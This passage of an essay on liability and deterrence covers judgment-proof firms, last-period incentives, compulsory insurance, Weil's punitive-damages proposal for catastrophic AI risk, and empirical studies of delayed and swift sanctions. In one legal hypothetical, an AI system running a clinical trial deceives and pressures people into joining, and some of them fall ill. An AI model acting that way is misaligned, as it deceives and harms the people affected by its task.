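The ceiling set by a firm's assets may also fall as the firm nears its end. In the formula, this last-period problem works like a higher discount rate. Suppose the company with the untested product has a 20% chance of failing in any given year, and its owners can take out the $10 million gain before it fails. Skipping the tests then becomes profitable at a delay of about 1.3 years, down from about 4.25. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists financial distress as a distortion separate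 from judgment-proofness, because a struggling firm may choose whatever helps it survive.

A plant or manager can also face a last period inside a healthy company with a long future. Coffee reported one account of a chemical company that dumped toxic mercury into the Niagara River. The plant manager apparently feared that if he met the environmental rules, the company would close his obsolete plant because it could not justify the cost of new equipment. In Coffee's numerical example, a crime with a 40% risk of detection may look bad to the company but still attract a middle manager who has a 50% chance of dismissal if he obeys the law and misses his profit target. A sanction on the company would barely affect him, while he could be dismissed that year.

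Managers who leave before the damages fall due are a milder case, because they usually have careers and savings that someone can still reach.

An AI developer might face an unusual kind of last period. Its managers may believe that AI will transform the economy before any court could rule on what they do this year, and that the judgment will no longer matter by then. Weil (2024) makes part of this case in *The limits of liability*, warning that liability is a weak tool if governments take over the leading laboratories as the technology grows more powerful, because many governments would be immune from suit and officials respond more to political incentives than to economic ones. Trout makes another part, arguing that an "existential race" for market share distorts what developers spend on safety. A company that expects to lose everything if it comes second has little reason to preserve assets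 to pay a future court judgment.

How much the belief weakens deterrence depends on how likely managers think they are to escape payment. If they think there is a 40% chance that no court will be able to collect in five years, the expected sanction falls to 60% of what it was, and damages would have to be two thirds larger to restore it. Only managers who are certain of escape can ignore a sanction of any size, and most people who forecast the future of AI give some weight to slower progress.

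Expecting to grow rich also differs from expecting to be beyond the law's reach. A developer that wins the race will have more assets for a court to take, so it will be less judgment-proof than it is now. But a $30 million penalty will matter little to it by then. Fines that scale with turnover help with that, as does any charge the developer must pay before the transformation.

### Insurance and minimum assets

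Compulsory insurance is such a charge, because the premium is due this year whether or not the firm will exist when the victim sues. It also covers losses that the firm could not pay itself. Firms without enough assets to pay for the harm they might cause will not buy this insurance unless they have to. Shavell's injurer, who has $30,000, would spend seven tenths of the premium for a $100,000 policy on losses that he would otherwise leave to his victims. In Shavell's model, a risk-neutral firm whose assets are smaller than the harm buys no insurance.

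Shavell found that firms take the right amount of care if the law requires full cover and insurers can see how careful each firm is. If insurers cannot see this, firms in his model take no care. In his example, a utility worth $200 million has to insure a nuclear plant for $1 billion. It might cut back on safety inspections because an accident would no longer cost it anything, whereas without the policy it would have $200 million at stake.

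To deter the firm that commits 1,000 acts a second, an insurer would have to count its acts and charge for each one. A premium of $1.50 per act would stop the firm at once, because each act earns it only $1, but a flat yearly premium would not. The policy would also need to be large, because at $3 of harm per act the firm would use up $1 billion of cover in under four days.

Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers could do this for most AI systems, citing the record of cyber insurance. For years, organizations did not have to report most attacks, so insurers lacked data. Insurers judged customers by questionnaires that missed how the safeguards worked, and they set most premiums by the customer's revenue or industry, which gave customers little reason to improve their security. A surge of ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, surprised insurers in 2019 and 2020, and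 they doubled or tripled many premiums. Schwarcz and Wolff expect that insurers of AI companies would likewise help customers limit liability but do little to reduce the underlying risk. They make an exception for risks such as crashes of self-driving cars, which are visible and frequent enough to measure.

Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, accepts that insurance often makes the insured less careful. He argues that whether it does more good than harm depends on the risk and on who sells the cover. He thinks it is most promising for catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than a firm's customers, because the market punishes firms least for those. His preferred rule would require cover only for catastrophes, forbid pure captives (insurers that a single company sets up to insure itself), and encourage one specialized insurer, ideally owned by the developers it covers. That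 insurer would have few customers and strong reason to study each of them. Trout concedes that it is unlikely to appear unless lawmakers require it.

The law could instead keep out firms with few assets, but Shavell objects that a minimum asset requirement excludes the wrong ones. Suppose a chemical plant could do several million dollars of damage, but the chance is so low that the expected loss is $100,000. A requirement to own $2 million would exclude operators who would be willing to pay the $100,000 and might run the plant with adequate care. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) again weighed better incentives against the loss of harmless firms.

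Asset requirements also become less effective as firms act faster. If the firm in the 42-hour example had to hold $3 billion instead of $300 million, breaking the rule would become profitable after 17 days. If the firm then acted ten times faster, it would again take only 42 hours. Unless a requirement rises with the number of acts a firm can commit, it only delays the point at which violations become profitable.

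### Owners, managers and prison

A court can hold a parent company liable for its subsidiary, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil, or an employer liable for its employees. Shavell thought this would reduce risk to the extent that the other party has assets of its own and can control what the injurer does. In the 42-hour example, it would work if the owners had to pay out of their other wealth. Ordinary shareholders do not, because limited liability caps their loss at what they invested. In the later article *Crime and the Corporation*, Coffee describes society's choice as between holding executives responsible for corporate crime, which runs against the American legal tradition, and holding shareholders responsible, which is always limited by that cap.

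The cap on fines does not limit prison terms. Coffee noted that the cap matters much less for a human offender, because the state can threaten to jail him. A manager who changes jobs can still be jailed, so his departure does not weaken this threat as it weakens fines on the firm.

Prosecutors have to prove intent, though, and Coffee thought this exceedingly hard for most safety and environmental offences, where those involved can tell themselves they made a judgment call. He also thought that lower and middle managers commit most corporate crime, under pressure from above, and that senior executives influence the decision only indirectly. He proposed prosecuting the firm and the individuals together, often on the same evidence and at the same trial, because each then has reason to give evidence against the other. If an AI agent commits the act, prosecutors need to find a person who knew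 enough to be guilty, and the agent may have no stake in the outcome.

### Rules that apply before the harm

Shavell's 1984 article *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* compares the two approaches on four considerations. Liability does better if firms know more about their risks than officials do, and it costs less to run because courts act only after a harm. Regulation does better if firms could not pay for the harm they might do, or if victims are unlikely to sue. Since a single activity can have all these features, Shavell favoured using both.

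Regulation avoids the problems of limited assets and last periods because an inspector can check a safety valve before a plant opens, regardless of the owner's wealth. Shavell (1986) identifies two limits. A rule is only as good as the regulator's knowledge of what to require, and a firm that follows it still pays nothing for the harm it causes, so it may engage in the activity too much.

Weil relies heavily on the first limit. He does not trust Congress to know what would make an AI system safe, and liability leaves that question to the companies, which have more expertise. By contrast, Weil (2024) reports in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see tort law, the law under which injured people sue, mostly as a "gap-filler" until proper regulation arrives. The disagreement is about who knows more, and the answer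 may differ from one risk to another. A regulator that doesn't know how to make AI agents safe could still require a developer to log what its agents do.

### Charging for the near miss

None of these replies makes a firm pay for a harm that would bankrupt every insurer. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes a way to collect for such harms before they happen. If an AI system caused a smaller harm that a court could deal with, but that might easily have been far worse, the court would add punitive damages for the larger risk the company took.

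Weil's example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot find enough volunteers by honest means, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part, and some of them fall ill. They could already sue for their injuries. Under the proposal, the jury would also ask how likely a catastrophic failure of the system had looked when the company deployed it.

Suppose a system had a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing a million people. At $10 million a life, the expected harm is $1 billion. If there were a one-in-ten chance that a smaller, related accident would bring the company to court first, the damages in that case would have to include $10 billion for the company to face the full cost of the risk. If the chance were one in a hundred, the figure would be $100 billion, which no insurer now covers and few companies could pay. The proposal therefore depends on catastrophes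 being fairly likely to be preceded by related accidents that are fairly small.

Weil acknowledges in *The limits of liability* that his mechanism cannot deter the building of a dangerous system that would give no warning shots. But these smaller accidents don't have to happen for the mechanism to work. Companies only have to expect that they probably would, and ideally the fear of punitive damages makes companies so careful that nobody ever pays any. This is a pure deterrence argument, and it moves the sanction to a time when the company and the courts still exist.

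One objection is that companies would learn to prevent the small accidents without making the large one less likely. In a discussion of his post *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil agreed that this was a danger. He proposes making damages highest when the steps that would have prevented the small harm would also have reduced the catastrophic risk, which would give companies the most reason to take precautions that reduce both. But a jury would have to estimate that connection, along with the odds of a disaster that has never happened. Weil replies that juries can be quite inaccurate as long as they do not err consistently in one direction, because companies respond to the average damages they expect to pay.

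American courts are another obstacle because they award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and constitutional due process limits how far such awards can exceed ordinary damages. Economists A. Mitchell Polinsky and Shavell argued long ago that punitive damages should make up for cases where a wrongdoer escapes liability, but courts did not adopt the idea. Weil told AXRP that nobody should count on courts to follow his advice either, though a state legislature could drop the recklessness requirement.

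Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, also raised the constitutional point and doubted that the damages would change behaviour. Forerunners of a catastrophe may be hard to identify, and courts would estimate their link to the catastrophe case by case, with widely varying results. Companies would receive such a faint and noisy signal that they might consider good lawyers a safer investment than good engineering.

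Trout proposes that the government charge developers in advance for every large training run, the process that produces a new model. The fee would rise with the estimated risk of disaster. Officials would get the estimates by surveying experts, including the developers, under a payment scheme designed to reward honest answers. He contrasts this with the fees that the United States charged nuclear operators for government cover, which depended only on a plant's maximum power and so gave operators no reason to run it more safely.

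Weil's scheme now also includes advance payment. A talk that Harvard College (2026) advertised for February described strict liability, punitive damages for uninsurable risks, and compulsory insurance that scales with a model's dangerous capabilities. Insurance would also address developers whom no sanction would worry because they sincerely believe their systems are harmless, since they would have to persuade a more cautious insurer. Neither his scheme nor Trout's binds a foreign developer with no assets in the country where the harm occurs, unless treaties let courts enforce one another's judgments or the developer needs something from that country. And, as Trout points out, a government is itself judgment-proof against extinction, so the fees could affect what developers do beforehand but could not pay anyone afterwards.

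## Experiments on swift and delayed punishment

In the economic model, delay weakens a sanction only because a later payment is worth less today. But the Italian jurist Cesare Beccaria argued in 1764 that the sooner a punishment follows a crime, the more firmly people connect the two. If he was right, slow courts deter less than the model implies, and prejudgment interest cannot make up the difference.

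To test whether delay weakens deterrence, researchers need a sanction that stays the same while its timing changes. Court reforms rarely provide one, because a faster court may also convict more people or punish them differently.

The best evidence also concerns specific deterrence, the effect of a punishment on the person who receives it. The claim that slow law still restrains firms is about general deterrence, the effect of the threat on everyone, including people whom no court ever punishes, because firms would have to take care before any court has acted against them.

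### Late speeding tickets

Dušek and Traxler (2024), in *Swiftness and Delay of Punishment*, studied speed cameras on five commuter roads in Říčany, a town just outside Prague. The cameras recorded every passing car, speeding or not, so the researchers could follow the same car for months. The town sent a ticket to the owner of any car that exceeded the limit by at least 14 km/h. The study focused on minor offences, which made up about 90% of tickets and carried a fine of 900 crowns (about $40), due 15 days after delivery. The fine did not rise for repeat offenders.

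The first delays were accidental. The town could not send tickets from a camera until the national police approved it, and the police approved the cameras one by one in late 2014. In March 2015 a fifth, much busier camera began operating, and the office fell so far behind that tickets went out a median of 90 days after the offence. The data include 14,251 tickets from this backlog period.

From October 2015 to January 2017, the researchers had the town's software put each day's offences in random order. One clerk sent roughly a third of the recent cases within four days, and the rest typically waited two to four weeks. This period added 11,232 tickets.

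Drivers slowed down as soon as a ticket arrived. Before the ticket, cars in the backlog sample broke the speed limit on about 25% of recorded trips. That share then fell by 10.8 percentage points and stayed down for the 24 weeks that the study followed them. Drivers whose tickets came one, two or three months late slowed down about as much as those whose tickets left within four weeks. The estimated differences were all below one percentage point, in a sample of 539,850 trips by 9,069 cars. Given the margins of error, delay could have reduced a ticket's effect by about a fifth, but not by much more. In the randomized period, with 307,531 trips by 6,687 cars, tickets sent within four days did not reduce speeding any more than later ones.

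Most experts had instead expected faster tickets to reduce speeding more. Dušek and Traxler invited 1,900 economists and criminologists who had published on crime to take a survey, which 203 completed. They told the respondents that a ticket sent after one to two weeks cut the speeding rate by 10 points. On average, the respondents predicted a drop of 15.6 points for a ticket sent within four days and 6.6 points for one sent after four to eight weeks. Nearly half of those who answered a more general question thought that swiftness plays a major role in deterring people who have already been punished, although 35% knew of no evidence on the question and 22% called the evidence scarce.

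Dušek and Traxler explain the result with a model of learning. Drivers do not know how likely a ticket is or how much it will cost, and they update their guesses when they get one. They learn the same thing from a late ticket as from an early one. The delay can only change how soon they expect to pay the next fine, which matters only because they discount future payments. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a $40 fine due in 100 days is worth about $39 today.

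The result therefore counts against Beccaria and fits the economic model. But a dollar is too little to change how people drive, so we cannot use the study to estimate how much a delay of several years weakens a sanction.

*Experience with Punishment and Specific Deterrence* (Dušek and Traxler, 2015), an unfinished draft from the same project, reached a different conclusion. Using the first 15 months of records, it reported that tickets reduced speeding more than twice as much if drivers received them within a month of the offence. The 2024 paper deserves more weight because it has more data and the random assignment, but the finding changed so much between versions that it needs confirmation elsewhere.

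### Delay as a sign of weak enforcement

Delay did affect whether owners paid on time. In the backlog period, they paid 72.2% of fines on time when the ticket was sent between five days and four weeks after the offence. The rate was 5.3 percentage points lower for tickets sent after four to eight weeks and nearly seven points lower for those sent later, relative drops of 7 to 9%.

Discounting cannot explain the drop, because the delay is already over when the ticket arrives and every owner then has the same 15 days to pay. Dušek and Traxler think owners take a late ticket as a sign of a badly run office that may never pursue an unpaid fine. They also considered that owners might have known the town had only a year to collect. In that case, payment should have kept falling as delays grew, but it levelled off after three or four weeks.

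The evidence for this effect is weaker than the headline figure suggests. It comes from the accidental backlog, and the randomized period could not confirm the effect because fewer than 3% of its tickets were sent more than four weeks after the offence. The randomized tickets offer some support at the shortest delay. Sending them the day after the offence raised on-time payment by 4.2 percentage points from a base of 76.5%, although a difference of that size could plausibly be due to chance.

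If firms reason like the car owners, delay can weaken deterrence by lowering their estimate of p, the probability of the sanction, as well as by postponing the payment. If the managers of the company with the untested product think a regulator is slow because it lacks staff, they might lower their estimate of the chance of a successful lawsuit from 50% to 45%. Skipping the tests would then become profitable at a delay of about 3.1 years rather than about 4.25. A firm with good lawyers may judge the regulator by its record of cases instead, so slowness would weaken deterrence less if the regulator nearly always wins.

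### Waiting for the verdict and waiting for the penalty

Drivers caught by a speed camera learn of the offence and the fine from the same ticket, but offenders in court often learn the verdict well before they pay or go to jail. In *Efficient Institutions and Effective Deterrence*, Buckenmaier, Dimant and colleagues (2020) separated the wait for the verdict from the wait for the punishment in a laboratory experiment with 296 people at Harvard University.

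Participants guessed which of 32 cards a computer had drawn, over 28 rounds. A correct guess earned $1 and a wrong one 40 cents. In four rounds they could cheat to collect the dollar, but each act of cheating took $5 from a sum that the researchers might donate to Doctors Without Borders. An investigation then had a 25% chance of catching the cheater, who would pay a $1 fine and sit out a round.

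All participants faced the same penalty and the same odds. The researchers varied when participants learned the result of the investigation and how long after that the penalty was imposed.

| When cheats learned the result | When the penalty fell | People | Share of chances to cheat that they took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same round | 1 round after cheating | 66 | 38.2% |
| Same round | 3 rounds after cheating | 85 | 53.2% |
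| 2 rounds after cheating | 3 rounds after cheating | 69 | 50.4% |
| 2 rounds after cheating | 5 rounds after cheating | 76 | 37.5% |

People cheated least when the penalty came fastest or slowest. The differences between the 53.2% group and the two extremes were statistically significant at the 5% level (p = 0.03 and p = 0.02). There was weaker evidence that the 50.4% group differed from the extremes (p = 0.09 and p = 0.07). People who had already cheated once showed the same pattern in their later choices.

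No standard theory predicts this pattern. Cheating should rise steadily with delay if people discount later penalties, and fall if they dread a pending penalty. Jaynes and Wilson (2022) give the idea of dread some support in *Dreading delayed punishment*, where they suggest that people may prefer to take a sanction at once. Buckenmaier and colleagues conclude that a sanction should come either quickly or late and after a long uncertainty, but an unexpected pattern in four groups of 66 to 85 people is limited evidence for that conclusion.

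The result is also hard to apply to firms. Cheating raised a participant's earnings by about 58 cents on average, while the expected penalty, given a 25% chance of detection, was about 36 cents. Anyone who cared only about expected earnings would have cheated every time, in all four groups. Participants who didn't cheat must have had other reasons, such as honesty, concern for the charity or dislike of risk, which a firm that weighs only expected profit does not have.

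The delays also lasted only a few rounds in a 45-minute session, and everyone collected their earnings at the end, so a late fine cost as much as an early one. Buckenmaier and colleagues say that future experiments should extend the delay to the real payout.

### Hawaii's swift-and-certain probation

Probation lets a convicted person stay out of prison under supervision. Hawaii began a programme called HOPE (Hawaii Opportunity Probation with Enforcement) in October 2004 with 35 people, many of them drug users who kept breaking the rules. *Managing Drug Involved Probationers with Swift and Certain Sanctions* (Hawken and Kleiman, 2009) describes the ordinary probation that HOPE replaced. People had a drug test about once a month, on a date they knew in advance. Officers often let violations pass, but when a court did act, it could impose months or years in prison.

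HOPE tested new participants six times a month on random days. Every violation led to a hearing, usually within 72 hours, and typically to a few days in jail. The courts could move this fast because each case concerned one recent violation and a light penalty. A probation officer filled in a two-page form, and the hearing took less than seven minutes on average. A firm that stood to lose hundreds of millions of dollars would insist on contesting the evidence, so courts could hardly treat it the same way.

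In the pilot, positive drug tests fell by more than 80% within three months. Police arrested participants less than half as often as similar offenders on ordinary probation, and participants spent about a third as many days in prison. Hawken and Kleiman report that a randomized trial in Hawaii produced very similar results.

The US Justice Department then funded a larger trial in one county each in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas. Lattimore, Dawes and colleagues (2018) report the results in *Evaluation of the Honest Opportunity Probation with Enforcement Demonstration Field Experiment*. According to CrimeSolutions, a Justice Department website that rates programmes, the researchers randomly assigned 743 people to HOPE and 761 to ordinary probation. HOPE did not significantly reduce arrests across the four sites combined, although it did in Arkansas and Texas. HOPE participants were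 less likely to fail a drug test after a year, but only 149 people in the two groups took that test. They also had more recorded violations, which may partly reflect closer monitoring. CrimeSolutions rates the programme "Ineffective".

Lattimore and colleagues concluded that HOPE worked as well as ordinary probation but no better, and that its median cost over six months was significantly higher. *Outcome Findings From the HOPE Demonstration Field Experiment* (2016), an earlier article on the trial, reported that courts revoked probation more often under HOPE at two of the sites.

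Supporters of swift punishment can point to differences between the programmes. Hawken and Kleiman had warned that a less skilful copy of Hawaii's programme might fail, and said that its probation officers were unusually well trained. CrimeSolutions notes that some of the four counties did not ensure quick hearings, although the evaluation rated delivery as good to excellent overall.

Neither the success in Hawaii nor the failure on the mainland isolates the effect of speed. HOPE raised the probability of a sanction (p in the formula), made each sanction lighter (F), and shortened the wait for it (T). The gains in Hawaii could have come entirely from the extra tests and the certainty of a hearing, as Dušek and Traxler point out.

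### Deterring the punished and deterring everyone

The Hawaiian pilot offers a hint about the effect of a threat. More than half of its participants never missed or failed a test in their first year, so the judge's opening warning and the frequent tests must have been enough for them. However, all of them had a criminal conviction, and some would have obeyed the rules under ordinary probation.

Researchers have rarely tested whether faster courts deter people the courts have not punished. Dušek and Traxler cite a 2008 study by Pellegrina, who found more crime in Italian regions with slower courts, but those regions may differ in other ways that raise crime. In an earlier study, Dušek found that a Czech reform that shortened criminal procedure had only weak effects on burglary and embezzlement. Nagin and Pogarsky asked people in a 2001 survey how they would respond to driving penalties, and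 the speed of the penalty did not predict whether they said they would offend. These studies all concern individuals, and most concern ordinary crime. They suggest that moderate changes in delay matter little, but they do not show whether delay matters to a company that may owe $1 billion in 20 years.

The ticket study cannot fill this gap because it tracks only cars whose owners received a ticket, so it does not count someone who slowed down after a neighbour complained about a fine. The cameras also had no warning signs and did not look like ordinary speed cameras, so many drivers probably first learned of any enforcement from their ticket. A large firm usually has lawyers who know the law before anyone enforces it, so it should rely less on being punished to learn what to expect, unless its conduct is so new that no court has ruled on anything like it.

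A late punishment also leaves more time to repeat the offence. Dušek and Traxler found that drivers with late tickets kept speeding until the ticket came, though they eventually slowed down as much as the others. The average car passed a camera about once a week, so a 12-week delay allowed one or two extra speeding trips. If an organization acted 1,000 times a second and changed its conduct only after its first penalty, it would commit about 7.3 billion acts in the same 12 weeks. Specific deterrence is of little use against such an organization, even if it learns from the penalty, unless the penalty arrives within hours or each act does almost no harm.

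## Studies of firms whose liability rose or fell

Research on firms can test general deterrence, which the speed-camera study could not. Courts and legislatures sometimes change the expected liability of one group of companies but not of a similar group, and regulators sometimes punish one company with the knowledge of others nearby. If expected liability shapes conduct, companies should take more care when it rises and less when it falls, including companies that no court has punished.

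### A fine on the mill next door

Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, followed 217 large pulp and paper mills in the United States from 1988 to 1996. Each mill's permit limited the suspended solids in its waste water and the organic matter, which uses up a river's oxygen. The mills had to report their discharges every month, and an employee who falsified a report risked jail. Regulators could therefore learn of most violations within weeks.

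Regulators seldom punished the violations they saw. The mills exceeded their pollution limits 423 times, and regulators imposed 24 fines, which averaged $48,000. Only eight of the 23 authorities fined anyone for this kind of pollution.

Shimshack and Ward, who had no change in the law to study, used a statistical model to estimate the effect of a fine on how often a state's mills broke their limits over the following year. The model allowed for differences between mills, states, years and seasons. One additional fine cut violations across the whole state by about 64%, with drops ranging from 31% to 75% across states. The fined mill's extra improvement over the others was too small to distinguish from zero, and including it raised the overall figure only to 67%.

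Their explanation is that mills do not know how strict their regulator is. Managers who hear of a fine on any mill in the state raise their estimate of what a violation will cost them, and lower it when violations go unpunished. Dušek and Traxler describe the same kind of learning among drivers, but the mills learned from fines on other mills.

The effect of a fine fades quickly. In the second year, the estimated reduction was 27%, based on a coefficient that was not statistically significant, so the effect may already have disappeared. Formal notices and orders that cost the mills no money had no detectable effect in either year.

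Regulators do not choose whom to fine at random, and if they tend to fine mills after an unusually bad spell, violations would fall afterwards anyway. But in these data bad spells faded within about three months, and the average fine came more than five months after the violation. A regulator who starts to fine mills may also become stricter in ways the records miss, such as warning phone calls, and this is harder to rule out. With only 24 fines, a few strict states could account for much of the result.

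Other research on pollution has found similar effects. In 2011, Wayne Gray and Shimshack reviewed the studies of environmental enforcement and concluded that inspections and fines reduce later violations at the plants inspected or fined and at others. Some plants that already obeyed the law cut their pollution further.

### Hospitals after caps on damages

With medical malpractice, researchers can study a change in the law itself. Several American states have capped noneconomic damages, which compensate a patient for pain, suffering and other losses that have no price. Suppose a jury would award an injured patient $400,000 for medical bills and lost wages and $1 million for pain. A $250,000 cap on the award for pain reduces the hospital's liability from $1.4 million to $650,000. The reduction is proportionally larger if the patient is a child or retired and has no wages to lose.

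Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, studied what happened to patients after states introduced such caps. According to Jotwell, a site where law professors review new scholarship, the five states were Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas, which adopted their caps between 2003 and 2005. Zabinski and Black compared the change in these states with the change over the same years in states that kept their existing law. They took their measures from a federal agency's list of often preventable hospital events, such as infections and errors during surgery.

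Preventable events became more common in the states with caps. The increase was in certain non-fatal events, according to the summary that Zabinski's employer published. It may also have been slow. *New Studies Show*, a fact sheet from the Center for Justice & Democracy, which opposes caps, quotes an early version of the paper that describes a gradual relaxation of care. This could happen if hospital staff kept their old habits for a while and managers spent a little less on safety each year.

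By contrast, Frakes and Jena (2014) found no substantial change in hospital deaths, avoidable admissions, cancer screening or childbirth injuries when states adopted caps, according to NBER's *Medical Malpractice Laws and Health Care Quality*. Their paper, *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, used hospital records from 1979 to 2005 and health surveys from 1987 to 2008.

Part of the disagreement may come from what each team measured. Deaths and admissions depend heavily on how ill patients are, which could hide a small change in care. Infections and surgical errors depend more directly on the hospital. But childbirth injuries are also a direct measure, so this explanation is incomplete. The two teams also studied different waves of reform, and the five states that adopted caps after 2002 contribute only the last few years of Frakes and Jena's hospital records.

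The wider literature leans towards finding no effect. In a 2020 review described by the UCLA Center for Health Policy Research (2022), Mello and colleagues compiled 37 studies of malpractice risk and the quality of care, 18 of them on legal reforms such as caps, and concluded that most of the studies found no association. Zabinski and Black themselves described the earlier findings as weak and often null in an abstract for the University of Chicago Law School's *L&E Workshop*. Jotwell's reviewer considered the evidence on car accidents mixed after nearly a dozen attempts to measure whether liability makes drivers more careful.

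Hospitals and doctors may be hard to deter. They usually carry insurance, and if the premium barely depends on how careful they are, a cap on damages changes little for the doctor. Many injured patients also never sue, perhaps because they cannot tell a mistake from bad luck. A paper mill had neither protection, because its own monthly report revealed the violation and it paid the fine itself.

### Drillers who had to buy insurance

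A firm with few assets has little to lose from a large judgment, and many small firms in the Texas oil and gas industry can cause expensive pollution. According to the American Economic Association, the state passed a law in 2001 that required drillers to buy private insurance for damages beyond what their own assets could cover. Insurers based each driller's premium on its safety record and its ability to pay for environmental damage. Small firms that had expected to escape these costs through bankruptcy now had to pay for them in advance.

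Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used state records to compare how small and large drillers responded to the rule. The large firms are a good comparison because they worked in the same industry, faced the same oil prices, and could already pay for most of the damage they might do. After the rule, small firms produced less and their environmental record improved substantially. Most of the production they gave up moved to larger firms with better environmental records. Some of it disappeared, mainly at wells that were expensive to run and whose total cost to society may have exceeded the value of the oil.

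Shavell, and later Schwarcz and Wolff, raised doubts about insurers who cannot tell how careful a firm is. The Texas result suggests that insurers there could tell well enough. But drilling is an old industry with familiar accidents, and insurers could consult the state's records of each firm's violations. An AI agent that manages customer accounts has no comparable history of claims.

The drop in production also matters for Shavell's objection that minimum asset requirements exclude firms that would have been careful. An insurance requirement can let such firms stay in business, because a small driller with a clean record pays less for cover than a careless one. Boomhower's findings suggest that this largely happened, since the wells passed to firms with better records, although some small firms with good records may also have found the premium too high.

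### Subsidiaries after a Supreme Court ruling

Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, studied a change in the opposite direction. Under the federal Superfund law (CERCLA), those responsible for hazardous waste must pay to clean it up. If a subsidiary cannot pay, the government wants to collect from its parent company. Lower courts had differed considerably on when it could, according to FindLaw's *Supreme Court Issues Major Decision Limiting Liability of Corporate Parents Under CERCLA*.

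In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court held that a parent is directly liable only if it manages, directs or conducts the subsidiary's operations that concern pollution. Taking an active part in the subsidiary's general affairs does not make it liable unless a court has grounds to pierce the corporate veil. The ruling removed much of the threat of liability in regions where the appeal courts had been harder on parents, but changed little where courts already followed a similar rule.

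Akey and Appel compared subsidiaries in the two groups of regions before and after 1998. Subsidiaries whose parents gained protection increased their toxic emissions by 5% to 9% relative to the others. They did not produce more, so the increase probably came from spending less on reducing pollution. In *Discussion* (2019), conference comments on the paper, Sussman puts the decline in pollution-reducing measures at 15% to 17% and describes the extra emissions as releases to the ground, the kind most likely to leave a site that needs cleaning up.

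The increase came mainly from the less solvent subsidiaries, which other explanations do not predict. A healthy subsidiary pays for its own cleanup whether or not its parent is liable, so the ruling should not have affected it much. If a subsidiary near insolvency cannot pay, either its parent pays or nobody does, and the ruling made it more likely that nobody would. If regions had diverged in the late 1990s for some other reason, such as faster growth in some local economies, there would be no obvious reason for the gap to open mostly among the weak subsidiaries.

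The response also came despite a very long legal delay. In the *Bestfoods* case, the parent owned the chemical business in Muskegon, Michigan, from 1965 to 1972. The federal government sued in 1989, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1998.

The findings of Boomhower and of Akey and Appel both support the theory of judgment-proof firms. Pollution fell when a law gave victims more to collect from, and it rose when a court left them with less. Neither effect was very large, and the Texas rule did not end pollution by small drillers. But both studies compare firms that faced the change with similar firms that did not, which most research on corporate misconduct does not do.

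### Managers and owners near the end

Researchers have found the last-period problem harder to test, because no statute changes how long a firm has left to operate. The main evidence comes from firms that were already failing.

In *Vicarious Liability for Fraud on Securities Markets* (1992), Jennifer Arlen and William Carney examined securities fraud lawsuits, concentrating on cases in which managers misled investors about their company's condition. They concluded that managers usually commit such fraud when the company is in trouble and they fear losing their jobs. These managers have little future salary to protect and may hope that business recovers before anyone notices. Arlen and Carney therefore doubted the value of making the company pay, since the cost falls on shareholders and the managers are likely to lose their jobs anyway. They preferred to hold the managers themselves liable.

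A collection of lawsuits includes only managers accused of fraud, so it cannot show how many managers of failing companies stayed honest. Failing companies may also attract more lawsuits because their shareholders have lost more money.

Owners can behave worse than managers, as George Akerlof and Paul Romer argued in *Looting* (1993), a study of bankruptcy for profit. One of their main examples was the American savings and loan industry, where many lenders failed in the 1980s. The federal government insured deposits, so depositors had no reason to withdraw money from a badly run lender, and its owners could keep borrowing when it was close to failing.

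Suppose a savings bank is really worth $3 million. If it makes a set of bad property loans that will lose $50 million in a few years, accounting rules let it report a large profit now, and its owners can pay themselves $10 million in dividends. Owners who meant to keep the bank would never make these loans, but owners who intend to default come out $7 million ahead, because they receive $10 million, give up a bank worth $3 million, and leave the losses to the deposit insurer.

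Akerlof and Romer described how some lenders produced such profits. They lent property developers enough to cover the fees and the first years of interest on the same loans, then recorded those payments as income. Akerlof and Romer distinguished this looting from gambling. A gambler in a failing bank makes risky loans and hopes they pay off, while a looter hardly cares whether they do, because he has his money before the loans fall due. A larger penalty on the bank would deter neither, because the bank would no longer exist to pay it. A supervisor who closed the bank or stopped its dividends in the first year would have prevented most of the loss.

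Akerlof and Romer's evidence comes largely from particular episodes, and they could not observe the 1980s without deposit insurance. Their cases establish that some owners exploited a last period that they had partly created, but they cannot show how many owners in the same position chose not to.

### Reviews of corporate crime research

The studies above are among the better ones, so on their own they give too favourable a picture. Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014) tried to gather all the relevant studies in *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, a systematic review for the Campbell Collaboration. They searched 41 databases and other sources and found 265 eligible studies of how laws, penalties, inspections and similar measures affect corporate offending. They converted the results to common scales and averaged them within groups of comparable studies.

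Of the 25 averages, 16 pointed towards deterrence, but only four were statistically significant and none was large. Most were based on fewer than ten studies.

These studies gave little evidence that punishment reduces company offending. In ten studies that related penalties to offending at a single point in time, the average correlation was 0.083, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.18 (a positive number means less crime). Five studies that compared two groups of companies gave an interval from −1.10 to 1.50, which is too wide to rule out much. Two studies that followed companies over time weakly linked punishment to more crime.

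Results for inspections and other regulatory policies conflicted. Eight studies that compared groups of companies found a substantial deterrent effect on average, while eighteen that used correlations found a slightly negative average and no deterrent effect. Results were most consistent for combinations of measures, such as inspections with fines, where the average correlation was 0.114 for companies and 0.096 for individuals. Both were statistically significant, but a correlation of 0.1 accounts for only about 1% of the variation in offending.

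These averages are even more doubtful because weaker research seems to exaggerate deterrence. Where Simpson and colleagues could compare designs, experiments found less deterrence than other studies, and studies of punishment that controlled for other influences found less than those that did not. Older studies usually found more deterrence than newer ones, and self-reports usually showed stronger effects than official records.

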